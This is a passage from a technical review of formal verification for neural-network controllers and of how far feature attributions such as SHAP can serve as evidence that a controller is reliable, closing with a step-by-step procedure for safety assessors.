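| Pitch up when more than y* below the line | Proved only for y* of at least 42 |
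| Steer moderately when within y* of the line at a moderate pitch | Failed for every y* |
| Pitch up when less than y* above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly | Proved for every y* |

Kessler and colleagues consider the distances in the first two rows too large to be useful. The drone's horizontal positions in the training data ranged only from 0.48 to 41.7. Without the special training, the drone could therefore be as far from the line as the length of its flight before the proofs required a correction.

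The researchers used CORA to test whether the drone would be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. A network trained to resist small changes in its inputs passed, and one with ordinary training did not. But the starting states differed only in height, which ranged from 1.43 to 4.29. The other five variables, including speed and pitch, each had one exact starting value, so the proof does not cover a drone released at even a slightly different pitch. When the researchers varied several starting values at once, CORA's estimate of the reachable states grew uncontrollably.

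Kessler and colleagues had already simplified the aerodynamic equations and ignored turbulence and sideways motion, but some calculations took more than eight hours. The network has only 11 hidden nodes, so its size was not the obstacle. They describe their training methods as helpful but limited in scope and usefulness, which they attribute to the limitations of the tools and the complexity of the drone's equations.

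### Models of motion and models of images

A closed-loop proof also depends on the model of the controlled system, and small changes to that model can invalidate the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified collision avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises turns. They divided the possible states into small cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could issue in each cell, and tracked which cells the aircraft could reach. With narrow limits on how the aircraft responded, it could not reach a collision under either system.

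The researchers then relaxed the assumptions. The proof for the climbing system still held when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by up to 6. It also failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late, because the system kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made the system provably safe again.

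The turning system was more fragile, even though both aircraft always flew at fixed speeds. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the proof failed until they trained new networks that issued alerts more often. They could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5 per cent. Their method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a failed proof does not show that a collision would happen.

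Verifying a controller that uses a camera also requires a model of images, because nobody can write down in logic which arrays of pixels show a left-hand bend. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each 5,120-pixel image from a driving simulator into eight numbers and a decoder turns eight numbers back into an image. Parameshwaran and Wang joined the decoder to the steering network, so the verifier could search a region of eight-number codes instead of a region of images.

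Each region was built from images with similar steering. One was the smallest convex region around a sample of the codes of images with steering values between 0.1 and 0.4, and the property to check was that the network's steering stayed within that range throughout the region. The verifier proved five properties of this kind for each of two steering networks, taking less than a second per property.

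These proofs apply only to images that the decoder generates. To extend them to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller reacts almost identically to an image and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1 per cent. They can measure this difference only on recorded images. The autoencoder was trained on images from one simulated track, processed to keep little except the lane markings. It is unlikely to generate a pedestrian or a snow-covered road, so the proofs probably do not cover such scenes.

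It is also unclear how much the properties require, because Parameshwaran and Wang describe the grouping of images in two ways. The formal definition groups images by the controller's own output. If the controller steered left at every right-hand bend, those images would belong to the left-steering region, and the property could still hold. Elsewhere, they describe the labels as steering recorded from the simulator's autopilot, which would mean the property compares the controller with the autopilot. Under either reading, the property is open-loop, so the proof does not show that the car stays in its lane.

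Some properties failed when the researchers retrained the autoencoder on altered images. With brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of normal, one network no longer kept its steering between 0.1 and 0.4 in the corresponding region. The other network passed this test but failed when the brightness range was widened to between 50 and 150 per cent. In that wider range, it also violated a basic requirement on the direction of steering.

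### Specifications that people misread

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language instructions for a robot into temporal logic, a language for requirements about events over time, and then plans actions that satisfy the translated instructions. The plan is correct only if the translation is right, each term refers to the intended object, and the robot's actions work as modelled. A person can check whether the translation matches what the user wanted.

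People may not be good at such inspections. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 participants to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which can state, for example, that a robot must always keep its distance from an opponent and eventually reach the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether it allowed a plan that lost, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

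Participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

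Presenting the specifications in English or as decision trees did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of people trained in a related logic. They did better overall, but they too found it harder to recognise when something did not satisfy a specification than when it did.

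The game was new to the participants and a mistake cost them only a small bonus, so engineers reviewing a system they know may do better. Controller A's specification is also shorter than any in the experiment. But the tendency to approve specifications that allow failure is a serious problem for safety reviews, whose purpose is to find such failures.

The fifth drone property is weaker than a reader might expect. It is supposed to limit how much the network's output changes when its inputs change slightly. In training, Kessler and colleagues used a sensitivity bound for all the inputs together, but the property they verified allows the output to change by up to L*/ε, where L* is a chosen constant and ε is the largest change in the inputs. The limit therefore becomes looser as the input changes become smaller.

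With L* and ε both set to 0.00001, the property allows each input to change by only 0.00001 but the output to change by 1. If the output is on a scale from 0 to 1, no network could fail this test. Both networks passed at every training point with this setting, but this is little evidence of robustness. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that their property is weaker than the bound they used in training.

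The result SAT can be misread. In the verification competition, it means that a tool has found a counterexample, but Parameshwaran and Wang use it to mean that the controller satisfies the property.

### A cruise controller with a proof for unlimited time

Despite these gaps, researchers can sometimes prove a strong closed-loop property. Teuber and colleagues did so for a neural network that controls a car's acceleration as it follows another car. They used differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Their method has three steps:

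1. Prove that a general driving strategy is safe for unlimited time. The strategy does not choose a single acceleration but defines which accelerations are allowed in each state.
2. Turn the strategy into a property of the network's inputs and outputs.
3. Use a verifier to check that the network always chooses an allowed acceleration.

The proof relies on a condition that remains true throughout the trip. If p is the gap, v is the relative speed and B is the strongest possible braking, the condition is

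p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².

A car closing at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2B) to slow to the speed of the car ahead, so the second part of the condition means there is still room to brake. Every allowed acceleration keeps the condition true until the next decision, so if it is true at the start, it stays true however long the trip lasts.

The third step checks a property that, like the ACAS Xu properties, covers only single decisions. The result still holds for whole runs because the property comes from a proof about the car's motion, whereas the ACAS Xu properties came from people's expectations of sensible advice.

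The first large network that Teuber and colleagues checked produced unsafe accelerations for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Their tool listed all the unsafe regions. They then retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in those regions. The final network was safe except in a small region with gaps of up to 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where they recommend a backup emergency brake.

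They also tried four tools that analyse a limited period of driving. Only one proved anything, and its proof covered 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009 per cent of the states.

The cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead drives at constant speed, so it does not cover the sudden slowing in the benchmark that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used. It also assumes that the controller decides at least every 0.1 seconds and that the strongest braking is 100 units. If the units are metres and seconds, this is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, far more than an ordinary car can achieve. A version for a real car would need realistic limits and a new check of the network.

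Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed a 30,000-step test without crashing, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions would cause trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the test almost never produced.

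## What agreement and disagreement show

The airship's 30,000-step test revealed none of the unsafe actions that verification later found. An attribution also uses a limited number of states, so it can look right even when the controller has a serious fault in other states. It can also look wrong for a controller that meets its specification.

For the braking controllers, an attribution looks right if it matches what the specification's writer expects, which is that the short gap and the high closing speed both increase braking and nothing else has much effect. Controller A's specification does not imply this pattern.

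### Four possible outcomes

| Attribution | Specification holds | Specification fails |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | Controller A | Controller B2 |
| Unexpected | Controller C | Controller C with the lamp signal subtracted |

Controller B brakes less at closing speeds above 0.8, but this fault is too mild to violate controller A's specification. Controller B2 has a steeper fault:

u = max(0, v − g) − 10 max(0, v − 0.9).

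The second term is zero at g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, and everywhere in the box between this state and each of the three baselines used earlier, so the gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same as controller A's. But at g = 0.1 and v = 1, the command is −0.1, so the car does not brake when closing at full speed on a car just ahead.

Controller B2 violates the specification wherever v > (8.7 − g)/9, which is about 8.9 per cent of the specified region. A verifier needs one query to find this fault, but ten tests at random states in the region would all miss it with probability (1 − 0.089)^10, or 39 per cent. Computing Shapley values at ten random states would do only slightly better. With the open-road baseline, the closing speed's score is negative in 11.6 per cent of the region, so all ten attributions would miss this warning sign 29 per cent of the time.

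Controller C adds a dashboard lamp signal w, between 0 and 1, to controller A's output:

u = max(0, v − g) + w.

With the lamp fully on at g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, and off in the open-road baseline, the Shapley values are 0.30 for the gap, 0.30 for the closing speed and 1 for the lamp, which outweighs the other two combined. The specification still holds, because w is never negative and can only increase braking. The attribution and the proof are both correct, but the specification covers only when the car must brake and does not forbid braking on an empty road, which controller C does whenever the lamp signal reaches 0.3.

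An unexpected attribution does not always indicate a fault. If w came from a rain sensor, braking harder might be sensible. The engineer has to decide whether the controller should use the input and, if not, write the missing requirement.

If the controller subtracts the lamp signal instead of adding it, the attribution is unexpected and the controller violates the specification. In the same state, the command is −0.4 and the lamp's score is −1, so the attribution identifies the cause of the failure. An attribution can also help locate controller B2's fault if the engineer computes it at a counterexample, with a nearby state that meets the specification as the baseline. Moving from g = 0.1 and v = 0.9 to g = 0.1 and v = 1 lowers the command from 0.8 to −0.1. The gap doesn't change, so the closing speed gets the whole score of −0.9.

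### A violation that the attribution ranked last

An attribution can look reasonable even at a counterexample. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example from earthquake engineering. It studies ensembles of decision trees that predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground towards a river bank or other open face during an earthquake. These models are not neural network controllers, but the study compares attributions and proofs in the same way.

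The models used data from 7,291 sites affected by the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Their four inputs were groundwater depth, distance to the open face, ground slope and the strength of shaking. One specification prohibited the model from predicting spreading where the groundwater was more than 5 metres deep. The most accurate model that Kumar verified was right for 82.5 per cent of the test sites, but it violated this specification and three others.

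At one counterexample, the groundwater was 5.65 metres deep and the model predicted spreading with a probability of 91 per cent. SHAP gave these scores, in log-odds:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance to the open face | +1.67 |
| Strength of shaking | +0.61 |
| Slope | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | −0.12 |

Kumar points out that an engineer would probably find this explanation convincing, yet the feature that made the prediction a violation ranked last. Groundwater's score had the right sign, because deep groundwater does reduce the risk, but it was far too small. The total log-odds were +2.31, so with the other scores unchanged, groundwater would have needed a score of about −2.43 to bring the prediction down to the threshold.

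SHAP calculated the scores correctly. But ranking features by the size of their scores draws attention to large effects, and the fault here was that deep groundwater lacked the large effect it should have had. An engineer who had written down beforehand how much deep groundwater should count might have noticed this.

Testing more inputs would not necessarily have found the violations either. For another specification, which covered sites far from an open face with weak shaking, Kumar evaluated the model at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points and found no violations, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations were in a region of the input space narrower than the spacing between the points.

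### Proofs that depend on the background of an image

Controller C shows that a property can hold even when the controller depends on an input it should ignore. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) looked for a related problem inside proofs. They studied classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, not controllers, and the property was that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount.

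Their tool, ProFIt, works as follows:

1. The verifier calculates the range of values that each node in the last hidden layer can take over the input region. Each range is called a proof feature.
2. ProFIt ranks the ranges by how much they could affect the result. The rank depends on the largest absolute value in the range and the weight of the node's connection to the output.
3. It discards groups of low-ranked ranges whenever the verifier can still prove the property without them.
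4. For each remaining range, it measures how the midpoint moves as the allowed change in each pixel grows. This gives a map of the pixels to which that part of the proof is sensitive.

For a digit classifier with ordinary training, the verifier proved the property for 459 of 500 images, and on average about two ranges were enough to preserve the proof. The most important range was sensitive to both parts of the digit and background pixels. In networks trained on deliberately altered images, the proofs depended less on the background. In networks trained to make the property easy to prove, the proofs no longer depended on most of the background or on some meaningful parts of the object. Proofs of the same property can therefore depend on quite different pixels.

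The evidence for this is mostly visual, because Banerjee and colleagues compared maps for example images and did not measure how often proofs depended on the background. They treated all background pixels as spurious, but an empty area can be informative, since it distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The maps are also gradients, so they have the usual limits of gradient attributions. A proof that depends on background pixels is still valid for every image in its region, so the concern is how the network will behave on images outside it.

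The inputs a proof depends on can also differ from those that most affect the output. Removing the lamp from controller C leaves controller A, which still satisfies the specification, so the proof does not depend on the lamp. An engineer who examined only the proof would see the gap and the closing speed but miss the lamp, which has the largest effect on braking.

ProFIt seems to have had no direct successor. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that a proof does not need, but it does so to make proofs smaller and easier to check, not to show which inputs they depend on. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for parts of a network whose role stays stable when the dataset changes slightly. For pictures of digital watches, the neurons it dropped responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with a watch, and the smaller circuit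 was more accurate. This supports the idea that unstable components can reflect spurious cues, but again only for classifiers, not controllers.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

Suppose a verifier has proved a property and the attribution shows the expected pattern. How much this should raise an engineer's confidence in the controller depends on whether the property implies the pattern.

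For example, a proof of monotonicity in closing speed rules out a negative Shapley value for a closing speed above the baseline, whether or not the controller is reliable. The scores must then agree with the proof if the explainer works correctly, so their agreement tests only the explainer. If the scores come with proved bounds from VeriSHAP, by Boetius and colleagues, there is less reason to doubt the explainer.

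If the property does not imply the pattern, agreement can be evidence of reliability. Consider only controllers that satisfy the property. Let a be the share of reliable ones that show the expected attribution, and b the share of unreliable ones that show it. If the probability of reliability was p before the engineer saw the attribution, Bayes' rule gives the probability after agreement:

p a / (p a + (1 − p) b).

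Starting from 50 per cent, the results for some illustrative rates are:

| Reliable controllers that agree (a) | Unreliable controllers that agree (b) | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Agreement is therefore strong evidence that a controller is good only if bad controllers rarely have sensible attributions, even when good controllers usually do. When both kinds of controller usually have them, as in the second row, disagreement changes the probability that a controller is good much more than agreement does.

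The value of b depends on the kind of fault. A controller that relies on a lamp will have an unexpected attribution in almost any state where the lamp is on, while a controller like B2 will have an expected one in most states. Expected attributions are therefore reasonable evidence that a controller does not depend heavily on an irrelevant input, but weak evidence that it has no rare and dangerous response.

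Agreement in many states can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because attributions for the same controller are not independent. If they were, ten agreements would raise the probability from 50 to 76 per cent, given rates of 90 and 80 per cent. Attributions for controller B2 agree with expectations in every state with a closing speed of 0.9 or less, so ten explanations from ordinary driving provide little more evidence than one.

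Nobody seems to have measured these rates for neural controllers. Researchers could do so by training many controllers, some with deliberate faults, keeping those that satisfy the property, and counting how often the reliable and unreliable ones each show the expected pattern. Without such measurements, an assessor has no good basis for choosing between the second and last rows of the table.

### The impossibility theorems

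There are theoretical reasons to doubt that the rates are favourable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours of a model, such as whether its output rises or falls when one feature changes slightly. It proves that the lowest true-positive rate over all models with one behaviour cannot exceed the highest false-positive rate over all models with the other, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing.

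The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and are also linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
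- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Two controllers with a single feature, the closing speed v, show why the result holds. Let v be 0.7 in the current state and 0 at the baseline. The first controller's braking command is v, and the second's is 4v/3 up to v = 0.6 and 1.4 − v after that. Both commands are 0 at the baseline and 0.7 in the current state, so by completeness the closing speed has a score of 0.7 in both cases. But a slightly higher closing speed increases braking in the first controller and reduces it in the second. The general proof similarly fixes the function's behaviour near the current state, then changes the function elsewhere until the score has the desired value.

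The plain gradient does distinguish these two controllers, since it is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, but it has no such guarantee for larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, which may not represent the networks people actually train. They proved that for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods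 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These experiments give stronger evidence than the theorem does that the problem occurs in practice. But they tested classifiers and one model that predicts the age of shellfish, not controllers, and they covered small changes around one input. A controller with a few inputs and a nearly linear control law, like the Delft flight controllers, could be much easier to explain.

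Another reply is that engineers often know something about the function, which can rule out the awkward cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the model's output alone would have allowed. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is. They become informative if the slope is also known to change only gradually. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help in the uninformative cases.

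A verifier can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. The slope of a ReLU network jumps when a node switches on or off, but a verifier can prove that no node switches within a certain distance of the current state. Within that distance, the gradient describes the controller exactly. A proof that braking never falls as the closing speed rises would rule out the second controller in the example above, but then the engineer already knows the direction of the effect from the proof and does not need the score.

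Günther and colleagues use a strict definition, under which an explanation is informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. An attribution could still be evidence that a fault is less likely without excluding it, which is how the 90 and 10 per cent rates in the table would work. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future research. Together, the two sets of results show that anyone who relies on agreement needs to provide evidence about the controllers in question, but they do not prove that agreement is worthless for every controller.

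Questions about small changes can also be answered more directly by running the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many evaluations this takes. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the inputs, and the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5 per cent in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For a single feature, five random evaluations will detect this with a probability above 90 per cent. For ten features that vary together, it takes about 20,000. Running a small controller that many times still takes little compute, and a verifier can often answer the question with certainty.

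Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had rankings unstable in this way. Two speed sensors on the same car are strongly correlated, so which one ranks first may depend on the random numbers used in training. If so, whether the ranking matches the order an engineer expects is close to a matter of chance.

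Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This gives a more stable picture of the training method and the data, but it does not explain the particular controller that will go into the vehicle, which may depend entirely on one of the two sensors.

### Where attributions are most useful

The best argument for attributions is that they suggest problems nobody has thought to specify. In the earthquake study, one of the four specifications required that stronger shaking never reduce the predicted risk. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje had already seen a violation of this in SHAP plots in 2024. The solver later confirmed it with a pair of inputs in which raising the peak acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 times gravity lowered the log-odds by 0.15. Kumar then retrained the model with constraints on the direction of three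 features' effects and proved that the new version met this specification. The new version still failed the other three specifications, and accuracy fell to 69.3 per cent.

This problem appeared in a plot covering many sites, although explanations of single predictions looked reasonable. Engineers searching for missing specifications should therefore plot scores against readings over a wide range of states. They can also track the scores over time. Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values at every step while they varied the pressure and demand in their compressed-air system, which showed when the controller's reliance on each input changed. The states around such changes are good candidates for verification.

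Attributions can also speed up debugging. A counterexample shows that a controller fails but not why, and comparing it with a nearby state that passes can narrow down the cause. For controllers trained on recorded demonstrations, *IF-CPS* (2026) estimates how much individual demonstrations contributed to safety violations. This is data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features, and it could help an engineer decide which demonstrations to remove or correct.

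For a controller with dozens of inputs, attributions can help an engineer decide which properties to verify first. For example, the sepsis policy's dependence on the previous dose is an obvious thing to test further. A misleading score does little harm in any of these uses, as long as the engineer checks what it suggests and does not skip features with low scores.

### A procedure for an assessor

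1. Write down the specification, the region it covers and the attribution pattern you expect. For each part of the pattern, note whether the specification implies it.
2. Record how the attribution will be computed before seeing any scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices that determine what a score means: the value function, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs and the rule for what the scores must add up to. Record the explained output and the exact version of the network as well.
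3. Run the verifier. If it finds a counterexample, decide whether the controller or the specification is wrong, whatever the attribution looks like. Compute an attribution at the counterexample, with a nearby passing state as the baseline, to help find the cause.
4. If the property holds, check the parts of the pattern that it implies. Treat any mismatch as an error in the tools or their settings until you have ruled that out, and give no credit to the controller for a match.
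5. Turn the remaining expectations into properties where possible, such as "the lamp never changes the command by more than 0.01", and verify them.
6. Investigate every unexpected score. If it reveals behaviour that the controller should not have, add a specification that forbids it and return to step 3.
7. If an expectation is impossible to verify, look for data on how often unreliable controllers show the same pattern. Without such data, do not count agreement as evidence of reliability.
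8. In the safety report, list the proved properties with their regions and assumptions, and keep the attributions in a separate section on diagnosis. Include the unexpected ones and say what you did about them.
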